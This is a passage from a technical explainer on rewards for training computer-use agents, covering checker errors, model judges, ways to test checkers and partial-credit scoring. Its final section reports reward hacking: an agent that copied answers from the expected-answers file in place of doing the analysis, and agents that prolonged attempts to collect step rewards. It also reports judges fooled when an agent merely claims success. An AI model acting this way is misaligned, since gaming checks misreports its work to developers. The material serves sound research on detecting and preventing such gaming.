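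Now suppose all four purchases go to the office, but the agent selects the saved address in two of them and types "12 Main St." in the other two. The strict checker gives the first two +1.62 each and the other two −0.54, the same as the attempts that bought nothing. This penalises half of the successes, but it still pushes the agent towards selecting the saved address, which is a correct solution. An agent can often learn a task despite false fails like these. It can't if the checker rejects every correct solution, because then all eight attempts score 0.

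A false fail does less harm when the reward is graded. The faulty darktable checker failed four of its ten checks no matter how well the agent tagged the photos. A perfect attempt therefore scored 0.6, the same score that an attempt would get for importing and rating the photos without tagging them. Training could still have taught the agent to import and rate photos, but not to tag them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error in a setting where they knew every right answer. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, and added errors to the checker on purpose:

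| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false fails | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | The model drops the mark, then learns normally |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Learning stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls at a lower level |
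| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Performance collapses to nearly zero |

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models learned to write with them. "Certainly" came before mostly correct arithmetic, while "python" came with Python-like code and made-up results for that code. The collapse could happen even if the checker made very few false passes at the start, so a low error rate before training is weak evidence that training will not collapse.

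Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, found much the same pattern. For random errors, they describe a simple measure of how much information the reward still carries:

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

The false-pass rate is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and the false-fail rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. J is 1 minus the sum of these rates. If they are 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, and in a simplified analysis the agent learns at about 70% of the normal speed. If J is 0, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, training makes the agent worse. But a checker that ignores addresses makes the same mistake every time, so its errors don't average out as random ones do.

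Persistent false passes aren't always very harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks with one of two sets of tests. The original set had about three tests per task and accepted some wrong programs, while the other had about a hundred. In the main model, the weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the final model did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The untrained model already produced the wrong programs, and training didn't make them more common. This held when Zhang doubled the training from 400 steps to 800, although larger models might behave differently.

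All of these results come from arithmetic, mathematics and code. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how checker errors affect agent training, so the size of the effect in computer use is unknown.

### Errors in real attempts

Several teams have measured how often checkers are wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models examined the actions and screenshots from every attempt, and two groups of people examined 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

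Sixteen of the 150 attempts (10.7%) had in fact done the task correctly. Another seven (4.7%) had failed because the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

Eight of the 57 OSWorld failures were false fails, as were 5 of the 23 from WebArena, a web benchmark that often compares an agent's answer with a stored text. None of the 24 failures from WorkArena, whose checkers read a business application's records directly, were false fails. That is encouraging for checks on program state, but the samples are small. If 10% of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time. Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their study doesn't measure how often these benchmarks accept wrong work.

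In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues looked for errors in their own checkers, which had already passed their first tests. They generated 450 simple tasks, had a strong agent attempt each one and saved the final state. A language model used the screenshots, actions and final state to judge whether the agent had met each requirement, and the checker separately tested the same state.

The two disagreed about at least one requirement on 159 tasks. Wei and colleagues attributed 76 of these cases to the checker, or 17% of all 450 tasks. A repair loop then rewrote the faulty code and ran it again on the saved state. It could change the checker and its documentation, but not the agent's work or the expected result. The loop fixed 68 of the 76 cases before reaching its limit, with 47 in the first round, 15 in the second and 6 in the third.

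The reference evaluator is a model, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a checker is right. If both make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate. If only the model is mistaken, the repair loop could change a correct checker to match the mistake. Wei and colleagues therefore also compared the checkers with human verdicts on 120 tasks. Agreement rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% afterwards, which suggests that the repairs mostly helped, though the checkers and people still disagreed on seven tasks.

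This method is probably better at finding false fails than false passes. Wei and colleagues chose tasks that the agent was likely to solve, so most of the final states should have been correct. A checker that accepts too much still gives the right verdict on correct work, so those attempts would not reveal that it is too lenient.

Developers can also miss false fails by blaming the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 checker defects, of which 24 were false fails and two were false passes. The researchers at first blamed the model in all but one case. The study may have found more false fails partly because people are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than an unearned success.

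*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for both overly lenient and overly strict checks in the checkers for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work. A language model read each checker's code and proposed possible faults, and a second model tried to refute them. Of the 158 suspected faults that the second model did not refute, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

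The team then tested some of these suspicions by running examples through the real checkers, and confirmed faults in 27 of the 82. One task is to assign transactions to customers. Its checker compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction is assigned to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction goes to "unknown customer".

### Full marks for the wrong number

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested directly for false passes. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and took the test's tasks from its own computer-use training dataset. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that checkers need careful testing, but other developers could easily repeat its simple test on their own checkers.

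Coding models had generated 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in each of the finished documents from 38 tasks, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the 38 checkers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five missed the error and still awarded 1.0, while the other 13 detected it but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

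The small deductions come from averaging. If every check has the same weight, one failed check out of 50 lowers the score by 2%, whether it concerns the main result of a financial report or the font of its title. A 10.7% drop corresponds to about one failed check in nine, and a 0.4% drop to one in 250.

GRPO can turn a small deduction into a large penalty, as with the missing search record, but this helps only if the attempts are otherwise similar. Suppose reports are scored on 50 equally weighted checks. Four reports get only the main number wrong and score 0.98. Four others get it right but fail three formatting checks and score 0.94. GRPO gives the first four an advantage of +0.94 and the others −0.94, so training favors the wrong number.

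Shi and colleagues recommend combining partial credit with hard gates on the essential facts. A gate on the main number would reduce the scores of the four wrong reports to 0 and leave the others at 0.94, which would reverse the advantages. The individual checks could still distinguish between reports that have the number right. But a gate needs a check that detects the error, and the checkers for 25 of the 38 documents had none, so a gate would have helped with only the other 13.

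Testing on the reference answer couldn't have revealed this, because a checker that accepts everything also gives the reference full marks. The test is still useful for finding false fails. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues had coding agents write checkers without seeing a reference solution, and the errors were mostly false fails. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, these checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but correctly rejected 89% of the incomplete or corrupted solutions.

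Scale AI's article also criticises two tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that succeeds can still score 0, the same as one that never tried, because of a slightly different route, a minor difference in formatting or a small timing offset. Failing an agent for its route or formatting would be a false fail, but a timing offset could be a real mistake if the user asked for an exact time. They don't report how many correct attempts the checker rejected.

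In the other task, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The checker makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. One leading model scored 0 while two weaker models scored 1. Shi and colleagues present this as a flaw in the grading. It may be, but the stronger model could also have made a mistake on this one task. The clearer problem for training is that an agent that completes most of the steps gets no reward. This task isn't typical of the benchmark, since *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of 27.25 scored checkpoints per task.

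### Testing a checker before training

The most basic method is to write positive cases, which the checker should accept, and negative cases, which it should reject. OpenComputer's module tests include both. CUA-Gym's solved and starting states provide one case of each kind, but they are usually far apart. A more useful set for the laptop task would include cases close to the boundary between right and wrong:

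| Final state of the shop | Correct verdict | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No order | Fail | Credit for doing nothing |
| $479 laptop, sent to the office | Pass | A requirement that no order can meet |
| A different laptop at $450, sent to the office | Pass | Accepts only the reference product |
| $479 laptop, office address typed as "12 Main St." | Pass | Address comparison too strict |
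| $500 laptop, sent to the office | Fail | Treats "under $500" as "$500 or less" |
| $479 laptop, sent to the home | Fail | No address check |

τ²-bench is a customer-service benchmark whose checkers compare database contents. To test these checkers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues used the reference solutions to automatically generate near-misses, which fall just short of being correct, and equivalents, which are correct but differ from the reference. On 33 of 146 tasks, the checker accepted at least one near-miss even though it rejected an agent that did nothing. These checkers rejected only 53% of near-misses on average. No checker rejected an equivalent, but the equivalents were simple, such as the reference solution with an extra step that only read data.

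Test cases can reveal only the faults they were written or generated to cover. They can also share an assumption with the checker. If both treat "under $500" as including tax when the user meant the listed price, the checker will pass every test and still be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* similarly warns that a reference solution may reach a required numerical threshold even though an agent that follows the written instructions can't, because the reference and the grading formula rely on the same unstated choice.

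#### Mutation tests

Scale AI's corruption test is a form of mutation testing, which checks whether a deliberate fault changes the verdict. Developers can also put the fault in the checker itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues delete one check at a time and rerun their test cases. If every verdict stays the same, the cases don't properly test the deleted check. For the laptop checker, deleting the address check should change the verdict on the order sent to the home. If it doesn't, either the test set has no such order or another check also rejects it.

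Corrupting a finished solution is easy to automate, but the result isn't always wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues made 133 variants of Terminal-Bench reference solutions by cutting the solution script short or damaging its output, for example by increasing a number by 10% or emptying a file. The official tests accepted 44 of them. The team found that 34 of these still met every requirement, in some cases because the change had removed only a printed message. The other ten revealed real faults in the tests. Someone therefore has to confirm that a corrupted solution fails the task before counting its acceptance as a checker error.

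Corruption tests also say nothing about false fails. A checker that rejects everything would pass them all.

#### Fuzzing

Fuzzing uses a program to generate many unusual inputs. For the laptop task, the program could create thousands of orders with different products, prices, quantities and addresses, then flag any on which two independently written checkers disagree.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied this idea to checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls, which are structured requests that an agent sends to software. Each test paired a deliberately faulty checker with a stricter one. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Because Ray built in the faults, these figures don't measure how often real checkers fail.

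The comparison was more useful for finding which corrections matter. For tool calls, checking that the agent had named the right tool reduced false passes only from 87% to 75%. Checking the values it supplied reduced them to 37%, and further checks brought them to zero on the generated cases. The same approach could show whether a shopping checker needs a stricter test of the price or of the address.

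A checker can appear strict only because it is failing, though. Ray also ran 80 wrong tool calls through an existing validation program, which accepted none, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Similarly, the darktable checker recorded a failed database query as a missing tag. A test report should therefore count errors separately from genuine rejections and include results on correct work.

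Ray's method also depends on the stricter checker. If both checkers accept the same wrong result, fuzzing won't flag it, however many cases it generates. The experiments used synthetic tasks and didn't train a language model, so they don't show how much fuzzing would improve an agent.

#### Perturbed solutions and real attempts

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, tested the checker for a benchmark in which agents use phone apps such as email and calendar through tool calls. The checker compares the agent's changes to the apps with a reference sequence. It ignores steps that only read information and allows independent changes in any order. (A language model compares flexible content such as the text of an email.)

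Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the solution valid or break it, then tested whether the checker's verdict changed accordingly. These tests check for both false passes and false fails, and developers can rerun them after every code change. But the team acknowledges that the tests catch only behavior it anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what an agent would do.

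They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The checker agreed with 98% of these labels. Its precision was 0.99, meaning 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. Its recall was 0.95, so it rejected about 5% of the correct attempts.

Real attempts can reveal solutions that nobody thought to test. For *OSWorld 2.0*, coding agents wrote tests for each task and two people completed the task independently, but the developers also studied attempts by several leading agents. They give an example of a possible false pass in a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A checker that looks only at the places along the way would accept a driving route.

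The drawback is that labelling is expensive. Developers also have to sample both accepted and rejected attempts, because reviewing only rejected ones, as Dong and colleagues did, can't reveal false passes. The errors a sample reveals also depend on how capable the agent is. A weak agent may never produce the nearly correct work that exposes a missing check, while a stronger one may find valid solutions that the checker doesn't recognise.

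Before training a coding model, Zhang collected 16 of its programs per task and recorded which passed the weak tests but failed the stronger set. These results predicted which tasks would produce the most false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A small sample like this can show developers which tasks to repair first, but they need a better checker for comparison.

A checker's errors may change as the agent improves, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false passes and false fails separately on the agent's own work, at the start and end of training.

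## Model judges, and tasks no program can check

Testing can expose a faulty checker, but it can't help when no program can check the result. Suppose a task asks for a diagram in Draw.io, a drawing tool, with an arrow from one box to another. A program can find the boxes, labels and arrow in the file, but Wei and colleagues point out that it may not be able to determine reliably whether the arrow connects the right two boxes. Layout and alignment cause similar problems.

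The usual alternative is a model judge, a language or vision-language model used to judge whether the agent completed the task. It normally receives the instruction, some screenshots, and a list of the agent's actions.

### The case for judges

A judge can work where developers have no access to the data a program would check. If an agent buys a laptop from a real shop, the developers can't query the shop's order records, but a judge can read the confirmation page. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges, adds that old attempts have no running software left to inspect.

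Some instructions also depend on meaning, such as "Find a laptop that suits a student who edits videos." Many answers would be acceptable, and a program would need a rule that covers them all. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI note that relying on programs limits how developers can word a task, because the outcome must be one that a program can check.

Finally, a judge needs no custom code, so it can score a new task as soon as someone has written the instruction. It may also accept a valid solution that a checker's programmer didn't foresee.

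### The same 120 attempts, scored twice

In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues compared the final checkers with a model judge on 120 completed attempts that people had labeled. Both scored the attempts against the same list of requirements. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more.

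| | Program | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people on the whole task | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| Agreed with people on individual checks | 97.3% | 92.2% |

On individual checks, the judge made nearly three times as many mistakes as the program. The gap is wider for whole tasks because a single wrong check can reverse the verdict.

The comparison favors programs in one respect, because Wei and colleagues had already excluded 17 tasks with at least one requirement that a program couldn't fully check, such as the arrow in Draw.io. The result therefore shows that programs are better only on tasks they can fully check.

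The checkers had also been through the repair loop described earlier. Before the repairs, they agreed with people on about 102 of the 120 tasks, only seven more than the judge did. Much of the checkers' advantage therefore came from repairs that a judge had helped to make.

### Different scores for identical work

A program normally gives the same score to the same files, but a model judge may not. Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Their program gave all three the same score.

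GRPO would turn this noise into a training signal. If those three scores made up a group, the advantages would be about −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, even though the attempts were equally good. With the program's scores, all three advantages would be zero. Like other random errors, this noise mainly slows training, but it can also hide small real differences.

Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. When they ran a judge twice on the same attempts, with the usual randomness in its output, 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. Its overall accuracy barely changed, which is reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, where each attempt gets its own reward.

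### What judges get wrong

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 attempts on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time.

On 284 especially hard attempts, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, while the average judge scored 52%. The human annotators had disagreed on most of these attempts. About 70% of the 284 were failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have done about as well as this one.

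The measure J from the previous section, which is 1 minus the false-pass and false-fail rates, shows how much information the verdicts carry:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | J, all attempts | J, hard attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
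| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every hard attempt, whether or not the agent had succeeded, so its verdicts were almost worthless there.

Most judges were too lenient. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was the most common mistake for every judge. One likely reason is that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the judge did. The text is useful evidence, but relying on it lets an agent fool a judge by claiming success.

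Asking several judges doesn't solve this, because they tend to be wrong about the same attempts. A majority vote among the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

Judges were also poor at grading quality. Sun and colleagues asked them to rate how efficient each successful attempt was and how well its actions matched the user's intent. The best judge scored only 63.5% on a measure that gives each rating level equal weight. This result is a reason to be cautious about asking a judge for a single quality score, though it doesn't test partial credit for failed attempts.

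Cost is another obstacle. A modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained on attempts that several strong judges agreed on. Training raised the small model's accuracy on the hard attempts from 39.4% to 60.2%.

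### Better instructions for the judge

Both a judge's design and its underlying model matter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. The judge first writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, rather than looking only at the last few or trying to read a hundred at once.

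The judge produces two results. One is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. The other is a graded score for how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned / points available

If the agent finds the right laptop but the site requires a login it doesn't have, the outcome is a failure. The agent can still get full process credit because it couldn't have avoided the problem. A checker that read only the orders would give it no credit. The formula also leaves out criteria that turn out not to apply, such as a rule for what to buy if the first choice is sold out.

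Another step looks for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate, such as a warranty the user never asked for.

Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier had false-pass rates of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two older judges, and that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The older judges normally use older models, so the Universal Verifier's design may not explain the whole difference. However, Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement during development to better criteria. Common faults in the early versions included requirements that the user never stated and criteria that penalised one mistake several times.

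### Judges that inspect the software

Even a careful judge can't see a saved file in a screenshot, and the screen can be out of date. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updated a spreadsheet from the command line while the open window didn't refresh. A judge that saw only screenshots called the attempt a failure. The Interactive Reward Agent (IRA) opened the file and found the new values.

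IRA runs after the agent has stopped. It first reads the instruction and the initial and final screenshots, then proposes a list of conditions. For the laptop task, these might be the same four requirements that the checker tests. It then investigates each condition with tools that can read files and settings, run commands, inspect documents or operate the screen. If one source is inconclusive, it tries another. The reward is the share of conditions for which it found clear evidence, so it is graded and doesn't require a custom checker.

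Shi, Wu and colleagues tested IRA on 321 desktop attempts, treating the verdict of each task's existing script as correct. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, IRA was 86.9% accurate, compared with 78.5% when using screenshots alone. In 281 of the 321 tasks, the important evidence was in files or hidden settings, so the test favors a judge that can inspect them.

IRA accepted 8 of 169 failed attempts but rejected 34 of 152 successful ones. Many of its mistakes came from the conditions it proposed, which were sometimes too literal or omitted the need to save a change. A typical IRA verdict used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a verdict based on screenshots. A few long investigations raised the average to nearly 20 times as many.

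In a training experiment on OSWorld tasks, agents reached 34.9% when trained with the original scripts and 34.0% when trained with IRA's rewards. Training on automatically generated tasks that had no scripts gave 33.5%. These results suggest that IRA can be a workable substitute for scripts, although they don't show how much agents gained from either reward.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a judge should choose what to inspect. If a task requires speaker notes on every slide, one slide without notes proves failure, but a judge may needlessly compare every slide in turn. *VeriCUA* uses a small judge to list the checks and decide when it has enough evidence, and a second model to carry out the checks by operating the software.

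They trained only the judge. Its reward was highest for a correct verdict without further inspection, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the judge hadn't inspected anything. These rewards encouraged the judge to stop early when the evidence was clear and to investigate when it wasn't.

Without this training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with executable checkers about 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. The trained 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 74.1%, but the average hides large differences:

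| Benchmark | Agreement with checkers |
|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 82.0% |
| MobileWorld (phone) | 77.5% |
| WebArena-Verified (web) | 62.75% |

The judge was trained only on OSWorld, so some loss elsewhere is unsurprising. The checkers that supplied the reference answers can also be wrong. Inspection clearly helped on the desktop. Without it, the trained judge had to rely on the recorded attempt, and agreement was 74.1%.

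An agent trained with this judge's verdicts solved 47.14% of 280 OSWorld tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.93% before training, a gain of nine tasks. Training with verdicts from the untrained version of the judge led to a gain of five tasks, so the better verdicts added only four more.

Interactive judges can change the state they are inspecting, a problem that ordinary checkers mostly avoid. For example, a judge that opens a settings window might alter a setting by accident. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces interaction by having the judge review the screenshots first and use commands or the mouse only if the screenshots don't provide enough evidence.

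### Scoring each proposed action

The judges described so far score whole attempts. A process reward model scores individual steps, so it can also provide a per-step reward. Unlike a checker that runs after every action, it doesn't need to read the program's state.

In *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent first attempts tasks on live websites, and the system saves what it saw at each step. Training then takes place without the websites:

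1. The agent returns to a saved step and proposes several possible actions.
2. The process reward model reads the instruction, the action history and one proposed action. It also sees a screenshot with the target of the action marked.
3. It gives 1 if the action seems useful and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO compares the proposed actions with each other.

For example, if the laptop search results are on screen, opening a $479 laptop might earn 1 and opening a tablet might earn 0. The group of proposed actions can provide a training signal even if the original attempt failed. No website has to run these actions, so comparing eight of them takes much less work than making eight full attempts.

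On WebVoyager, a benchmark of live web tasks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 27.5% to 42.4%. An alternative that rewarded actions only for matching those in successful attempts reached 34.7%. When He and colleagues restricted both methods to the same steps from successful attempts, the process reward model's advantage shrank to about two points. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from learning from failed attempts as well.

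On Online-Mind2Web, another web benchmark, however, the matching method did slightly better, at 29.9% against 28.8%. GPT-5 judged which attempts had succeeded, so its errors could also affect these results.

A process reward model predicts whether an action will help, because nobody carries out the action. It might approve a click on "Place order" even though the agent wrongly chose the home address three pages earlier. Its rewards aren't differences in potential, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply. To discourage an agent from repeating the same steps, PRO-CUA relies on the model to identify redundant actions.

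Uniform leniency is less of a problem. One of the process reward models approved over 70% of actions and another about 50%, but the agents trained with them were similarly good. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward model's usefulness depends on whether it distinguishes good actions from bad ones in the same situation.

Judges can also give finer scores than yes or no. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, but its training experiments cover robotics and mathematics, not computer use.

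### Correcting for a judge's errors

If developers know how often a judge is wrong, they can adjust its rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, do this for a judge that sees the instruction and the final screenshot and returns 1 or 0:

corrected reward = (verdict − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

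The denominator is J. In the earlier example, with 10% false passes and 20% false fails, J is 0.7. An accepted attempt therefore receives 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1 / 0.7, or about −0.14.

These rewards are correct on average. The judge accepts 80% of genuine successes, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which rounds to 1. It accepts 10% of failures, so their average reward is 0.

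Developers estimate the two error rates from human-labelled attempts. The correction assumes that these rates stay the same for every task and throughout training. J must also be positive, and if it is close to zero, dividing by it greatly magnifies any remaining noise.

The correction is weak because it uses fixed error rates. Suppose a judge always accepts laptop orders sent to the wrong address but always rejects attempts that buy nothing. If 10% of failures are wrongly addressed orders and the other 90% buy nothing, the overall false-pass rate is 10%. The correction still gives every wrongly addressed order the same reward as a correct one. If training makes such orders more common, the measured rate also soon becomes outdated. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating separate rates for different kinds of task, which would help only if the errors within each kind were fairly uniform.

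They trained agents for macOS, Windows and Linux using PPO. Training on the corrected reward instead of the judge's raw verdicts raised the average success rate by 5.1 percentage points when each system had its own agent, and by less than two points when one agent covered all three.

It isn't clear that removing bias caused these gains. With fixed error rates, the formula only shifts and stretches the rewards. GRPO would cancel both changes, so the correction would have no effect with it. PPO can respond to the size of its rewards, so the stretching may explain part of the improvement. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

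The correction doesn't make rewards denser either, as Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge. If the judge rejects all eight attempts in a group, they all receive −0.14 instead of 0 and still tie.

### Combining programs and judges

Many tasks have some requirements that suit a program and others that suit a judge. Suppose the laptop task also asks the agent to email the office manager and explain its choice:

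| Requirement | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop costs under $500 | Program | Order record |
| It will go to the office | Program | Order record |
| The agent sent the email to the office manager | Program | Mail data |
| The email gives a sensible reason for the choice | Judge | Email and product page |

Shi and colleagues at Scale AI build their graders in much this way. They start with requirements written by people and convert each one into a program if a program can test it accurately. Counts and format checks are good candidates because they should give the same result every time. Each converted check must pass the team's corruption test before they use it. A model judge handles the remaining requirements.

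The judge's input needs testing as well. In one of their tasks, the software that prepared a financial memo for the judge extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. A perfect memo scored only 0.5, yet the judge passed the requirements about charts it hadn't received. After the team added a vision model to read the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98. The judge then also caught a chart that showed a loss as a gain, and that memo's score dropped to 0.35.

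A program can still check essential facts before calling the judge. If the agent sends the laptop to the wrong address, the program can withhold credit for the email, however highly the judge would have scored it, and skip the call to the judge.

Even with a small weight, the judge's mistakes can determine the whole update when the program's scores tie. Suppose the program's checks are worth 0.9 and the judge's verdict on the email is worth 0.1. All eight attempts pass the program's checks and send equally good emails, but the judge wrongly rejects two of the emails. Six attempts then score 1.0 and two score 0.9, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58 and −1.73.

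Developers could score identical emails several times to find out how much the judge's results vary, then treat smaller differences between attempts as ties.

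## How agents exploit partial credit, and the defences

If an agent sometimes produces wrong work that a checker or judge accepts, training can make that work more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. Partial credit creates more opportunities for this than a single verdict does, because an agent can exploit each check or step reward separately.

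### Gameable rewards and cheating agents

Shi and colleagues at Scale AI distinguish a reward that an agent could game from an agent actually gaming one, and they give an example of each from their own tasks.

The first task was to clean up disorganised data and present the results as a spreadsheet, a written report and slides. The score depended mainly on how closely these files matched the expected ones, so an agent could score well by copying the expected values without cleaning the data. This is a fault in the reward even if no agent exploits it.

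In the second task, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file of expected answers, opened it with a text-extraction tool and copied the answers word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. They would also have passed a stricter comparison with the expected answers. Only the record of the agent's actions showed that it had skipped the analysis.

Developers have to examine an agent's attempts to detect cheating, but they can repair a gameable reward without doing so. Shi and colleagues also warn against treating a weak reward as proof of cheating, since an agent that gets a full score from a lenient checker may have completed the whole task.

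A scoring rule can favour behaviour the developer doesn't want even when every check is correct and the agent isn't cheating.

### Stopping short

Suppose an agent has edited a workbook so that eight of its ten checks pass. It can stop there or try to pass the last two, which require restructuring the whole workbook. If the restructuring works, all ten checks pass, but if it goes wrong, it corrupts the file and none do.

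When the reward is the fraction of checks passed, stopping earns 0.8. Attempting the change earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so its average reward equals its chance of success. An agent that maximises reward should therefore attempt the change only if it is more than 80% likely to work.

Under the rule that Hu and colleagues use for TEV, their terminal agent, a pass is worth 1 point and the potential is worth up to 0.25. If the potential is 0.8, stopping earns 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, and a complete solution earns 1.25. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.2 / 1.25, or 16%. The same calculation for other scoring rules gives:

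| Scoring rule | Reward for stopping | Reward for completing | Trying pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of checks passed | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| T1's count, checks passed / 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% |
| T1's earlier rule, partial credit up to 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 | 32% |
| TEV, pass + 0.25 × potential | 0.2 | 1.25 | 16% |
| Success or failure only | 0 | 1 | 0% |

How much a reward discourages the final attempt depends on the size of the completion bonus relative to partial credit. T1's count has no bonus, so it discourages that attempt as much as the plain fraction does.

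A lower threshold isn't always better. A success-or-failure reward favours risking the workbook for a 1% chance of finishing it, which most owners wouldn't want. The thresholds also depend on how much a failed attempt destroys. If six of the ten checks still pass after a failure, the thresholds fall to 50% for the plain fraction and about 5% for TEV's rule. If the agent can save a copy and restore it after a failure, it loses nothing by trying.

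GRPO can cancel the effect of a completion bonus. Suppose seven of eight attempts stop at 80% and one tries to finish. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.475 if it succeeds and −2.475 if it fails, under both the plain fraction and TEV's rule, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Training then encourages trying to finish only if it works more than half the time, whatever the bonus. A completion bonus therefore needs a training method that preserves the size of rewards. Hu and colleagues' recipe subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the 16% threshold should roughly hold in their training.

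This calculation shows what the reward favours, but it isn't evidence that agents have learned to stop early. In one group of eight attempts that Hu and colleagues plot, their trained model submitted an incomplete database twice, but it could have mistaken the task for complete.

### Collecting credit for steps

Step rewards can also keep an agent working when it should finish. This can happen when the program rewards steps that merely look useful, because the agent can keep adding to its total by taking more of them. Rewarding changes in a potential avoids this, because the step rewards in an attempt can't add up to more than the potential the agent reaches.

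*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents trained at Apple on real iPhone apps. The rewards came from model judges, not from programs that read state. In an early run with GRPO, one judge gave 1 point for each step that seemed to make progress, and another gave 10 points for completing the task. An attempt could last 30 steps, so an agent could collect up to 30 points without completing the task.

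No reward in this run was negative. Rejected steps, running out of steps and continuing after the task was done all earned 0. An agent that completed a task in eight approved steps received 18 points. If the other three attempts in its group never finished but collected 24, 21 and 12 points, the successful attempt would get an advantage of about −0.15, so training would discourage it, while the failed attempt with 24 points would get +1.02.

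Duan and colleagues found that the agent learned to prolong its attempts to collect step rewards, though they don't report how much longer the attempts became. They then changed the reward in several ways:

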